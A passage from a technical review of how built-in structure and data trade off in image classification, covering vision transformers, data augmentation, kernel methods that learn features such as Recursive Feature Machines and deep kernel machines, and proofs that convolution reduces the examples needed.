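The larger network takes each image as one long list of numbers, yet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it outperforms the ResNet-18 trained on only the 50,000 training images. On ImageNet, it remains 18 points behind.

The first row is the most informative about prior knowledge. A network pretrained on 12 million photographs without augmentation reached 69.9% on CIFAR-10, while a network of similar size trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, with altered copies added as augmentation, reached 75.4%. Augmentation therefore helped more than pretraining on the 12 million photographs.

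Augmentation supplies prior knowledge, as the shifted copies did in the digit experiments. Each altered copy isolates the fact that one particular change does not affect the label. A new photograph of a different dog in a different place contains the same fact, but mixed with every other difference between the two pictures. For kernels, Li and colleagues proved that adding all shifted copies is exactly equivalent to pooling. Bachmann and colleagues found evidence of this prior knowledge in their networks' weights, where the features were clearly more local after training with augmentation.

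The network had still not fully learned to ignore an object's position. Averaging its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised accuracy by 8 points on ImageNet, where objects are often off-centre, but by only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, where they are usually centred.

### Vision transformers and the crossover

Between a fully connected network and a convolutional one lies the *vision transformer* (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted from language models. It cuts a picture into patches, typically of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. *Attention* layers then replace the vector at patch i with a weighted sum over all patches:

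outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The vector vⱼ is a linear function of patch j, and the weight aᵢⱼ depends on how well a second linear function of patch i matches a third linear function of patch j. A patch can therefore draw on any other patch in the image, and the network has to learn which ones matter. Other layers process each patch separately.

This design still has some built-in knowledge of images, since the patches are local and the network applies the same weights to each of them. But the network starts without any information about which patches are neighbours. Each position has a trainable vector, which is random at first. After training, nearby patches had similar position vectors, and the vectors reflected the rows and columns of the picture. Giving the network the two-dimensional layout from the start did not improve its accuracy, so at least this piece of prior knowledge can be learned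 from data.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained transformers of two sizes on three collections and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. JFT is a private Google collection.

| Pretraining pictures | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT, 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When trained on 1.3 million images, the transformers were less accurate than comparable ResNets, and the larger transformer was less accurate than the smaller one. The transformers overtook the ResNets when trained on the larger datasets.

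To locate the crossover, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both kinds of network on random subsets of JFT, then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen representation using a few ImageNet pictures per class. On 9 million pictures, a ResNet-50 was much better than a transformer that needs about as much computation. On 90 million or more, the transformer was better. The same reversal occurred with a larger pair of networks, so for these designs the crossover lies between 9 and 90 million pictures.

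With pretraining on all 303 million images, the transformer in the smaller pair reached 80.7% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, against 77.5% for the ResNet. The largest ResNet reached 87.2%, matching ViT-Large, but took twice as much computation to train. With this much data, the image prior thus increased the computation needed more than it limited accuracy. These ResNets also follow a design from 2015, so the comparison doesn't show how well later convolutional designs would do.

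Vision transformers also learn well from medium-sized datasets. ViT-Base, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, scored 98.95% on CIFAR-10. It made about a quarter as many errors as the best fully connected network from Bachmann and colleagues, which had learned from much the same photographs at lower resolution. Cutting the image into patches and sharing weights between them builds in only a little prior knowledge, but it seems to help a lot.

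### Whether an image prior still helps

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also built hybrids, in which a convolutional network processes the image before the transformer does. The hybrids were slightly more accurate than pure transformers on small computing budgets, but not on large ones. At the top of the range, a hybrid and a pure ViT-Large both scored 87.1% on ImageNet. The loss of the hybrids' advantage surprised them, because one might expect local processing to help at any size.

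Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the view that prior knowledge matters when data are limited. *IBiT* (2025) adds trainable masks that let a vision transformer imitate convolution, and reports significantly higher accuracy on small datasets. It also notes that ResNets still dominate in specialised fields where pictures are scarce and pretraining on photographs does not carry over. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes training a transformer partly on the outputs of a trained convolutional network, which supplies the prior knowledge through the training signal. The same method did little for fully connected networks, and the best such attempt that Neyshabur lists reached 74.3% on CIFAR-10.

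*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) compares convolutional networks, locally connected networks and transformers on artificial data with a known hidden structure, built up in levels from small units to larger ones. The locally connected network learned the lowest level about as fast as the convolutional one but fell behind on the higher levels, where its loss curve had the same shape as the transformer's. Weight sharing therefore mattered more at the higher levels, which qualifies Neyshabur's result that locality matters most.

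Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, add that this advantage depends on the images. In their model, a network learns to match a convolutional one from a stream of new examples. When different positions contain similar values, as they do in photographs, and each network uses a learning rate suited to the length of training, the locally connected network performs better early in training and the convolutional one performs better later. If both networks instead use the same small learning rate and the labels are noisy, the locally connected network ends with lower error, even though weight sharing matches the task exactly.

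None of these studies uses hundreds of millions of photographs, so they don't show whether a convolutional prior still helps at that scale. Results on artificial data may not answer this question either, because photographs only roughly fit the assumption behind weight sharing.

### What limits the exchange

Data and prior knowledge can partly replace each other, but replacing prior knowledge takes much more data. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network needed augmentation and about 240 times as many labelled pictures as ResNet-18 to match it. Bachmann and colleagues found that the reducible part of the error fell in proportion to N^(−0.35) for N pretraining pictures, so each halving takes about seven times as many pictures, and this factor does not shrink with scale.

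Experiments with fully connected networks use small images partly to limit computation. Neyshabur notes that the number of weights in a fully connected copy of a convolutional layer grows with the fourth power of the image's width, because the layer's inputs and outputs both cover the whole image. Going from CIFAR-10's 32 pixels to the usual 224 multiplies the number of weights by 2,401.

Prior knowledge can replace data only to the extent that it is correct. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) made pictures of random noise, adding one faint stripe pattern to those in one class and subtracting it from those in the other. A flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly. With 10,000 training examples, several leading convolutional networks fitted the training pictures almost perfectly, but for many stripe patterns they classified new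 pictures poorly and did worse than plain logistic regression. Pooling caused much of the problem. It averages over neighbouring positions, which weakens fine stripes, and then keeps only some of the averages, which mixes what is left of the stripes with noise from other frequencies. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, the networks' accuracy became nearly the same for every pattern.

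## Kernels given learned features

Another way to separate the two explanations is to add learning to a kernel method. If networks outperform kernels because their representation is trained, a kernel method should catch up once it has a trained representation, whether that comes from a network or the kernel method learns it.

### Classifiers on frozen network features

A simpler approach is to reuse features from a trained network. People train a network on a large set of labelled pictures, remove its last layer, freeze the other weights, and fit a linear or RBF classifier to the resulting features for a different task. The kernel is therefore fixed for the new task.

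Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2014), in *DeCAF*, trained a network with AlexNet's architecture on ImageNet and fitted linear classifiers to its frozen features. With 30 training pictures per class, these classifiers reached 86.9% accuracy on Caltech-101. The network of Jarrett and colleagues, trained only on Caltech-101 pictures, had reached 64.7% with the same number per class. But the best earlier system, which combined kernels on five kinds of hand-designed features, had scored 84.3%, so the features learned on ImageNet beat hand-designed ones by less than three points on this dataset.

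In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) trained linear SVMs on features from another ImageNet network for a range of tasks. The SVMs' average precision on PASCAL VOC 2007 was 77.2 out of 100. The best method without a trained network in their comparison had 71.1, and the refined Fisher vectors of Sánchez and colleagues had 61.8.

The gap between frozen features and hand-designed ones shows how much a network can learn about pictures in general from a different dataset. It does not separate the effect of training from that of architecture, since the frozen features come from a convolutional network. The two approaches also use different amounts of data. The classifier may be trained on only 3,000 Caltech-101 pictures, but its features were learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs that the hand-designed systems did not use.

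Comparing frozen features with full fine-tuning measures only what a network gains by adjusting an already trained representation to the task. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2019) makes this comparison for 16 ImageNet networks on 12 other datasets. Fine-tuning was more accurate for nearly every pairing of network and dataset. A network's ImageNet accuracy closely predicted its accuracy on the other datasets, with a correlation of 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 after fine-tuning.

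Frozen features did not always transfer well, however. Several common ways of limiting overfitting slightly raised a network's ImageNet accuracy but made its frozen features much worse for other tasks. On two small datasets of closely related classes, pretraining on ImageNet helped very little, even with fine-tuning, because the features that distinguish one car model from another have to be learned from pictures of cars.

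Recent theory describes how pretraining affects what a network learns later. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyse a very simple network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, where each weight is a product of two trainable numbers, one per layer. Among all the solutions that fit the new task's data, fine-tuning picks the one with the lowest total cost. For a small weight z on feature d, the cost is about z²/2s_d, with

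s_d = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b_d/c)²)) + γ²

Here b_d is the weight that feature d had after pretraining, c is the overall size of the starting weights, λ (between −1 and 1) compares the sizes of the two layers, and γ is the size of the new last layer. If c = γ = 0.1 and λ = 0, a feature with b_d = 1 has s_d = 2.22, and a feature that pretraining left unused has s_d = 0.41. The penalty on the unused feature is therefore more than five times as large, so the network tends to reuse features it learned in pretraining.

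Anguita and colleagues find that a fine-tuned network can both reuse and refine its pretrained features if its earlier layer starts with smaller weights than its later one. This helps when the new task needs only some of those features. In experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the same starting-weight settings affected accuracy on new images. Anguita and colleagues also cite earlier findings that fine-tuning can beat a linear classifier on images like the training ones but do worse on images of a different kind.

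### Recursive Feature Machines

A kernel method can also learn features without a network. The idea came from an observation about trained fully connected networks by Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. If W is the weight matrix of a layer, then |Wx|² = xᵀWᵀWx, so the matrix WᵀW records which directions of the input the layer amplifies. In trained networks, WᵀW was close to proportional to

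M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

where ∇f lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's inputs. Layers thus amplify the directions that change the output most. For four tasks on photographs of celebrities' faces, such as detecting a necktie, the correlation between the two matrices in the first layer was at least 0.97.

M requires only a predictor with a gradient, and a fitted kernel method has one. The *Recursive Feature Machine* (RFM) works as follows:

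1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix.
2. Fit kernel regression with the kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖_M), where γ is a constant and ‖x − x′‖²_M = (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′).
3. Compute the gradient of the fitted function at every training picture, multiply each gradient by its own transpose, and average the results to get a new M.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new M, and stop after a few rounds.

Suppose the fitted function is f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂. Its gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, so M has 9 and 1 on the diagonal and 3 elsewhere. The points (0, 0) and (1, −3) were originally √10 apart. Under M, their squared distance is 9 − 18 + 9 = 0, so the next kernel treats them as the same input, which is right because f has the same value at both. On real data, the gradient varies from image to image, and M shrinks unhelpful directions without removing them.

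The features an RFM learns resemble those of a neural network. On 12 face-classification tasks, the leading direction of M had a correlation above 0.99 with that of a trained fully connected network's first layer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also trained an RFM on 553 photographs of aeroplanes and trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. Training accuracy was 100% from the first round, while test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% as M concentrated increasingly on the star.

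That is real feature learning, but the learned feature is a shortcut. Networks also learn shortcuts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick, and it relied mostly on the eyes. Covering the eyes lowered its accuracy by 27 points, while covering the lips lowered it by less than 4.

### Learning patch features

For the face pictures, M is 27,648 by 27,648 because each picture is treated as one long vector. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to patches. Its method, ConvRFM, starts from a CNTK, takes gradients with respect to each patch, and averages their outer products over all positions and pictures. With 3 by 3 patches in three colours, M is only 27 by 27. The same M reweights every patch, so the learning step has locality and weight sharing built in.

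A deep version of ConvRFM draws random filters whose covariance is the learned M, applies them and a nonlinear function to the images, and runs ConvRFM again on the result. The network in the comparison has three convolutional layers of 64 channels.

| Dataset | Fixed CNTK | ConvRFM | Deep ConvRFM | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 81.4% | 85.0% | 87.3% | 84.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 91.8% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
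| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 86.0% | 86.7% | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.6% | 37.6% | 37.6% | 29.8% |

Learning adds 5.9 points on house numbers, 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and nothing on CIFAR-100. It helped on the three datasets where the small network beat the fixed kernel, which suggests that the kernel and the network benefit from similar features. (Beaglehole and colleagues report the best of several training rounds for the kernels and the best epoch for the network, so all the learned scores are a little flattering.)

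The CIFAR rows also show that this kind of learning helps a weak architecture very little. These kernels have no global pooling, and Arora and colleagues' pooled CNTK had already reached 77.4% on CIFAR-10 in 2019. The small network is also a weak baseline, since a larger convolutional network in the same study, SimpleNet, scored 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on house numbers.

ConvRFM does much better than a fixed kernel when the useful part of the picture is small and surrounded by noise. When Beaglehole and colleagues placed MNIST digits at random positions in larger pictures of random noise, the fixed CNTK fell far behind the network as the noise grew, but ConvRFM did not. The deep version of ConvRFM scored up to 5 points higher still. Unlike a fixed kernel, ConvRFM can learn to ignore the background through its matrix M.

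The leading directions of M looked like edge detectors, even for a kernel trained only on house numbers, and they picked out the edges of quite different objects in ImageNet photographs. Whitening also reweights the input with a matrix, but it needs no labels. It added about eight points to the Myrtle5 kernel, much more than M adds to the CNTK on CIFAR-10.

### Where the recursive method fails

Work from 2025 and 2026 has tested the method's foundations, mostly on arithmetic and tables of data. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, point out that the link between WᵀW and gradients is an educated guess from experiments. They derive an exact relation in its place. When a network has finished training with weight decay of strength λ, the gradient of the total loss with respect to W is zero. Multiplying that equation by Wᵀ gives

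WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ

where h(xᵢ) is the input to the layer for example i and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. They also construct training problems in which the original guess is nearly uncorrelated with the true WᵀW. In practice the choice seems to matter little. Averaged over 120 tabular datasets, an RFM using the exact relation scored 85.2%, the original RFM 85.1%, and the same kernel without learning 83.7%.

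The choice of kernel can matter more. *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (Ruan, Liu and Jordan, 2025) studies a simpler model that learns one weight per input variable. With a Laplace kernel and independent relevant variables, every stopping point of training within a bounded region gives a nonzero weight to each variable that predicts the label by itself. A Gaussian kernel detects such a variable only if its effect has a linear part. Both kernels can miss a variable that matters only in combination with others, because training does not move its weight away from zero until the others have nonzero weights. This may be a problem for images, where a single pixel reveals almost nothing about the class. However, the theorems do not cover images, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

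Two studies found failures of RFMs in modular arithmetic, where the task is to predict the remainder of a + b after division by a prime such as 61. Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, reports that RFMs trail networks when some labels are wrong, when the classes are unbalanced or when the numbers have a complicated encoding. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, trained an RFM on all pairs (a, b) except those with a = b, and it got every missing pair wrong. Removing one random pair from the training set raised accuracy with a Gaussian kernel to 98%. Swapping a and b leaves the full training set unchanged, and the kernel generalised only after that symmetry was broken.

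It is unclear how much of this carries over to photographs, which lack these exact symmetries. Yadav and colleagues found that, on small images, RFMs were nearly as robust to tiny adversarial changes as the fixed kernels they started from, though further rounds of feature learning could erode this advantage.

### Kernels learned at every layer

An RFM learns a linear reweighting of its input. Other methods learn a new similarity at each of several layers, as a deep network does.

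Mairal's convolutional kernel networks were an early example of kernels with learned features. Each layer approximates a fixed kernel between patches with a limited number of filters, so that the inner product of two patches' filter outputs is close to their kernel value. The layer then averages over nearby positions, and the next layer repeats both steps on the result. The 2014 version learned its filters from unlabelled patches and used labels only to train the final classifier. The 2016 version trained the filters on the labels by gradient descent, and the best CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 82.2% to 89.8%.

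Not all of those 7.6 points come from the labels, because the later network was also deeper. When trained with labels, the method is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary convolutional network with an unusual nonlinear function. The kernel determines the shape of each layer and provides a sensible starting point for training by gradient descent.

*Deep kernel machines*, from Laurence Aitchison's group in Bristol, are designed to avoid features altogether. *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) first explains why an infinitely wide network with random weights learns no representation. It describes each layer ℓ by a table G_ℓ of similarities between all pairs of training inputs. Once the labels are known, the probability of these tables depends on two terms. The first measures how well the last table predicts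 the labels, and the second measures how close each table is to K(G_{ℓ−1}), the one the architecture would produce by itself. Only the second term grows in proportion to the width, so at infinite width the labels have no influence and every G_ℓ equals K(G_{ℓ−1}), which gives the conjugate kernel.

Their remedy is to copy the labels as many times as there are units, so that both terms grow together. Training then maximises

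log P(Y | G_L) − Σ_ℓ ν_ℓ KL(G_ℓ ‖ K(G_{ℓ−1}))

The first term favors tables that predict the labels Y. KL measures the distance between two normal distributions whose covariances are the learned and default tables, and the constant ν_ℓ sets how strongly layer ℓ is penalized for departing from its default. For a single picture with default similarity k and learned similarity g, KL is ½(g/k − 1 − ln(g/k)), which is 0 when g = k, 0.15 when g = 2k, and 3.3 when g = 10k. When the ν_ℓ are very large, the model reduces to the fixed kernel.

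Learning a full table of similarities for 50,000 pictures would take far too much computation, so the method learns tables for a much smaller set of artificial inputs and uses them to predict the similarities of real pictures. *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2023) added convolution, using the same rule of summing over patch offsets that defines the fixed convolutional kernels. The paper's largest model reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100.

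The main problem was overfitting. *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* addresses it with a method modelled on dropout. Each training step replaces the learned tables with random ones whose average equals the learned values. Lower-precision arithmetic also made training about five times faster, which allowed more epochs. Accuracy rose to 94.5%.

| Method | Learned from the labels | CIFAR-10 |
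|---|---|---|
| Convolutional kernel network, 2014 | Final classifier | 82.2% |
| Convolutional kernel network, 2016 | All filters | 89.8% |
| Best fixed kernel, 2023 | Final classifier | 91.2% |
| Deep kernel machine, 2023 | Similarities at every layer | 92.7% |
| Deep kernel machine, 2024 | Similarities at every layer | 94.5% |
| ResNet | All weights | about 95% |

The best deep kernel machine has an error of 5.5%, compared with 8.8% for the best fixed kernel, which closes most of the gap to an ordinary ResNet. Some of this improvement may come from differences in architecture and training, though Milsom and colleagues largely credit the learned representation. The fixed kernel comes from the Myrtle architecture, while the deep kernel machine uses a design modelled on ResNets, and the two had different training procedures. A comparison with the tables held at their defaults in the same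 architecture would better isolate the effect of the learned representation.

The claim that these models have no weights also needs qualifying. To make convolution computationally feasible, Milsom and colleagues train matrices that combine the artificial inputs into patches. The algorithm applies these matrices to the table of similarities in the same way that a convolutional layer applies its filters, so the kernel method that comes closest to a ResNet has something like trained filters.

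### Whether representation learning needs a network

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that representation learning largely sets neural networks apart from other models but is "not unique to neural networks". Like Hanada, Wilson treats training a network's features as choosing its kernel, that is, learning a measure of similarity for the task. To predict a face's angle, for example, a model should treat two different people at the same angle as similar, even though their pixels differ greatly. Wilson points out that when people claim networks can do something kernels can't, they nearly always assume a fixed kernel, although researchers have studied ways to learn kernels for decades.

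The CIFAR-10 results support this. Once a kernel method can learn its similarities from the labels, it gets within about half a point of a ResNet. But the kind of learning matters, since learning one matrix M for all patches in an RFM hardly helped on CIFAR-10. This may be because an RFM uses the same M everywhere. Wilson notes that the similarity a network learns can change from one region of the input space to another, and that such similarities are notoriously hard to learn by other means.

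Even if networks are not the only way to learn a representation, they may still take the least computation. Wilson more cautiously calls them "a relatively efficient way" to learn features in high dimensions, and adds that nobody is quite sure why. For photographs, training times support the stronger claim by a wide margin. The deep kernel machine of 2023 took about 77 GPU hours to reach 92.7% on CIFAR-10, which was one or two orders of magnitude faster than computing an exact fixed kernel. A year later, Keller Jordan's *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* presented a convolutional network that trained more than 80,000 times faster than the kernel machine. Jordan had tuned the network for speed and the GPUs were not the same, but these differences cannot account for a factor of that size.

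On tabular data the ranking reverses. Across the 121 datasets that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, RFMs averaged 85.4% accuracy and took 40 minutes in total, while fully connected networks averaged 79.4% and took 5 hours. These datasets average about 29 input variables, so the matrix M is small. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, M would have almost 23 billion entries. ConvRFM avoids this by working on patches, but it must compute a convolutional kernel, which takes a lot of computation for the same reasons as other exact kernels of this type.

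On larger photographs, the practical way to use a kernel that learns is to start from a network's features. *DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026) fits an RFM to the frozen image features of CLIP, a network pretrained on a far larger collection of captioned pictures. The RFM adapts these features to the task, and *DANCE* uses the similarities it learns to produce sets of candidate labels that contain the right one with a chosen probability.

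## Proofs that architecture reduces the data needed

The kernel methods that come closest to a trained convolutional network learn their similarity measure from the labels, but they also have convolution built in. Theorists have calculated how many examples a method needs with and without such built-in structure. For fully connected networks, the calculation starts from a symmetry of gradient descent that training cannot remove.

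### Rotating the pixel space

A rotation here means multiplying the list of d pixel values by an orthogonal matrix U, which preserves all lengths and inner products. It replaces each pixel with a weighted mixture of all the pixels, rather than turning the picture on its side, and the result looks like noise to a person. Shuffling the pixels is a special case.

A fully connected network learns equally well from rotated and unrotated pictures, as Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) show in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* A unit in the first layer computes w · x. Since (Uw) · (Ux) = w · x, rotating both the pictures and the first layer's weights leaves every unit's output unchanged, and therefore the loss too. Gradient descent preserves this match. The gradient with respect to w is a weighted sum of the training pictures, Σ cᵢxᵢ, and the numbers cᵢ are the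 same in both cases. With step size η, one step on the rotated pictures therefore gives

Uw − η Σ cᵢUxᵢ = U(w − η Σ cᵢxᵢ)

which is the rotated version of the weights that the original pictures would have produced. The same is true after every later step. Gaussian starting weights are as likely to be Uw as w, so the trained network is, on average, exactly as accurate on rotated pictures as on the originals.

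The argument holds for any depth and width, and for training with momentum, weight decay or a changing learning rate. It applies both to networks whose representation changes a great deal and to those in the lazy regime. Linear, polynomial and RBF kernels have the same property because they use only inner products and distances.

A fully connected network therefore cannot benefit from the fact that two pixels are neighbours, because it would do equally well on pictures rotated in pixel space, which have no neighbouring pixels. It can still use regularities that survive the rotation, such as the fact that photographs vary much more along some directions of pixel space than along others.

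A simple task shows how the rotation symmetry increases the data needed. Each input is a list of d values, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that value. A method with the rotation symmetry can base its prediction only on the inner products between the new input and the training inputs. After fewer than d/2 examples, at least half of the positions have never held the nonzero value. If a new input's nonzero value is in one of those positions, all its inner products are zero regardless of its sign, so the method has to guess. Its overall error is therefore at least 25%. A convolutional network that applies one weight at every position and adds up the results only has to learn the sign of that weight.

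### A task with a proven gap

Li and colleagues prove a much larger gap on a different task. Each input consists of 2d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and the label indicates whether the sum of the squares of the first d values is greater than that of the last d. In an image, this would be like asking which of two colour channels is stronger. To get the error below a certain constant, a fully connected network needs a number of examples proportional to d², while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that does not depend on d.

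The proof of the lower bound has four steps:

1. Normally distributed inputs have the same distribution after any rotation. A method with the rotation symmetry therefore has the same error on this task as on every rotated version of it. If n examples are enough for one version, they are enough for all of them.
2. Write a for the first half of the input and b for the second. The rotated versions include the task of finding the sign of a · Ub for every d by d orthogonal matrix U, because |a + Ub|²/2 − |a − Ub|²/2 = 2a · Ub.
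3. An orthogonal matrix has d(d − 1)/2 free numbers. One can therefore choose about (C/ε)^(d(d−1)/2) of these tasks, for some constant C, so that any two of them disagree on a fraction of at least 2ε of all inputs. A predictor with an error below ε can match only one of them.
4. Each label carries at most one bit of information, so picking out the right task takes at least as many labels as the base-2 logarithm of the number of tasks, which is proportional to d².

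In 2004, Andrew Ng used the rotation symmetry to show that some methods need many more examples than others. Li and colleagues point out that Ng's technique finds a hard task only for a training algorithm fixed in advance, so a task that is hard under one learning-rate schedule might be easy under another. Their own task is hard for every algorithm with the symmetry.

On this task, the convolutional network needs far less data than a fully connected network that trains every layer, because its wiring already pools the two halves separately. It only has to learn two output weights and a constant, so gradient descent on the last layer is enough and the representation can stay untrained.

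A regression version of the task gives explicit numbers. The target is Σ αᵢxᵢ² with unknown coefficients αᵢ, and ε is the squared error as a share of the average squared label. Guaranteeing an error of ε for every choice of coefficients takes a method with the rotation symmetry at least

(1 − ε) d(d + 3)/2 − 1

examples, while a convolutional network needs at most d. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so for ε = 0.1 the two numbers are about 4.25 million and 3,072.

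Li and colleagues also tested the channel task in experiments, using random noise and CIFAR-10 photographs as inputs. The label was whether the first colour channel was stronger than the second. The convolutional networks had 10 channels per hidden layer, and the fully connected ones had thousands of units, up to 10,000 per layer. The convolutional networks were consistently more accurate on both kinds of input, so the gap is not limited to normally distributed data. However, the label was still artificial and suits a convolutional network.

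### Ways around the rotation argument

The rotation argument does not cover every training method. Adam uses a separate step size for each weight, so its steps depend on the coordinate axes and a rotation changes the outcome. Penalties that push individual weights to zero have the same effect. In both cases, however, shuffling the pixels the same way in every image does not change the outcome, and Li and colleagues prove a weaker bound from that symmetry alone.

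Their example is a row of d pixels, all black except two white ones. The task is to tell whether the white pixels are next to each other or have one black pixel between them. A fully connected network trained with Adam needs at least d/10 pictures to bring its expected error down to 25%, or at least 100 pictures for 1,000 pixels. With fewer, one can often find a shuffling of the pixels that leaves every training picture unchanged but turns a test picture of one kind into one of the other kind. The network cannot distinguish these two pictures, so it gets one of them wrong. A convolutional network that fits nine training pictures has a 99% probability of classifying every picture correctly.

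These symmetries help explain the results on fully connected networks. Neyshabur's β-LASSO pushes small weights to zero, which breaks the rotation symmetry but not the shuffling symmetry. The converted networks of d'Ascoli and colleagues started from weights with a convolutional layout, so neither argument applies to them. Neither argument applies to training with data augmentation either, because augmentation uses the position of each pixel. This is consistent with how much augmentation helped Bachmann and colleagues' fully connected networks.

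### What shift invariance saves

The symmetry argument shows that missing structure can be expensive, but not how much each kind of structure is worth. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, calculate the value of one of them, invariance to shifts. Their inputs are random signals of d values with a fixed total length, and the target stays the same when the signal shifts and wraps around at the end. They compare a standard kernel h with its average over all d shifts T:

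H(x, x′) = (1/d) Σ_T h(x · T(x′)/d)

Both kernels learn the target in stages, first the part that is linear in x, then the quadratic part, and so on. The standard kernel learns the part of degree ℓ once the number of examples is well above d^ℓ. The averaged kernel needs only well over d^(ℓ−1) examples, so building in the invariance reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of d.

The saving comes from having fewer coefficients to estimate. With 30 values, there are 465 different products of two values, and a standard kernel has to find a coefficient for each. A target that ignores shifts must give x₁x₂ the same coefficient as x₂x₃, x₃x₄ and so on. Only the distance between the two values matters, which leaves 16 coefficients. In simulations with 30 values, the error of each kernel dropped at roughly the predicted numbers of examples:

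| Target | Standard kernel | Shift-averaged kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of single values | d = 30 | a constant number |
| Sum of products of two neighbours | d² = 900 | d = 30 |
| Sum of products of three neighbours | d³ = 27,000 | d² = 900 |

The invariance can also come from the data. Li, Wang and colleagues proved that training on all shifted copies is equivalent to using the averaged kernel. But averaging a standard kernel's predictions over all shifts after training brings no significant improvement. If the kernel has too few examples to learn the quadratic part, its predictions for that part are almost zero, and so is their average. This result holds for large d and need not apply to every network. For instance, averaging predictions over crops of the test pictures did improve Bachmann and colleagues' networks.

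Mei and colleagues then tested the two kernels on MNIST digits, shifting every training and test digit by a random amount so that the invariance held exactly. The averaged kernel reached the same error as the other kernel with far fewer examples. To see what determined the saving, they kept only the strongest frequencies in each digit, from 20 up to all 784. The saving first grew with the number of frequencies, then levelled off because the remaining frequencies vary very little. On real pictures, averaging is therefore likely to reduce the data needed by a factor well below the number of pixels.

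A factor of d is a large saving, but it does not change how steeply the number of examples needed grows with the complexity of the target. For a cubic function of 784 pixels, it reduces that number from about 480 million to about 610,000, ignoring constants. In the doctoral thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) therefore calls the gains from shift invariance modest. The gains can be exponential for richer sets of changes, such as shifts that move different parts of a picture separately. These changes resemble the small deformations that Petrini and colleagues studied.

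### Patch size and how fast the error falls

Locality can change both the constant factor in the error and the rate at which the error falls with more data. For a target that is only moderately smooth in d dimensions, the error falls roughly as n^(−1/d) for n examples, which is too slow to be practical for images because d is so large. Researchers have measured faster rates for leading convolutional networks on ImageNet, between n^(−0.3) and n^(−0.5).

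Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, study a target that is a sum of random functions, each depending on t neighbouring values of the input:

f(x) = Σᵢ g(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the patch at position i. They fit it with a kernel that compares patches of s values, where s is at least t. If the number α describes how smooth g is (g is at least m times differentiable when α > 2m), the test error falls as

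error ∝ n^(−α/s)

provided that the target is not too smooth compared with the kernel. The size of the whole input does not appear in the exponent.

The formula n^(−α/s) comes from counting the patterns that kernel regression can learn. With n examples, it learns roughly the n patterns with the largest kernel eigenvalues. For a patch kernel, these are waves across the s values of a patch, slowest first. The number of waves with frequencies up to k grows as k^s, so n examples are enough for frequencies up to about n^(1/s). The part of the target made up of waves with frequencies above k shrinks as k^(−α), which is n^(−α/s) when k = n^(1/s).

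For α = 1, the patch size has an enormous effect on how much more data it takes to halve the error:

| Values per patch | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 8 times |
| 9 (a 3 by 3 patch) | 1/9 | 512 times |
| 1,024 (a whole greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels) | 1/1,024 | 2^1,024 times, a number with 309 digits |

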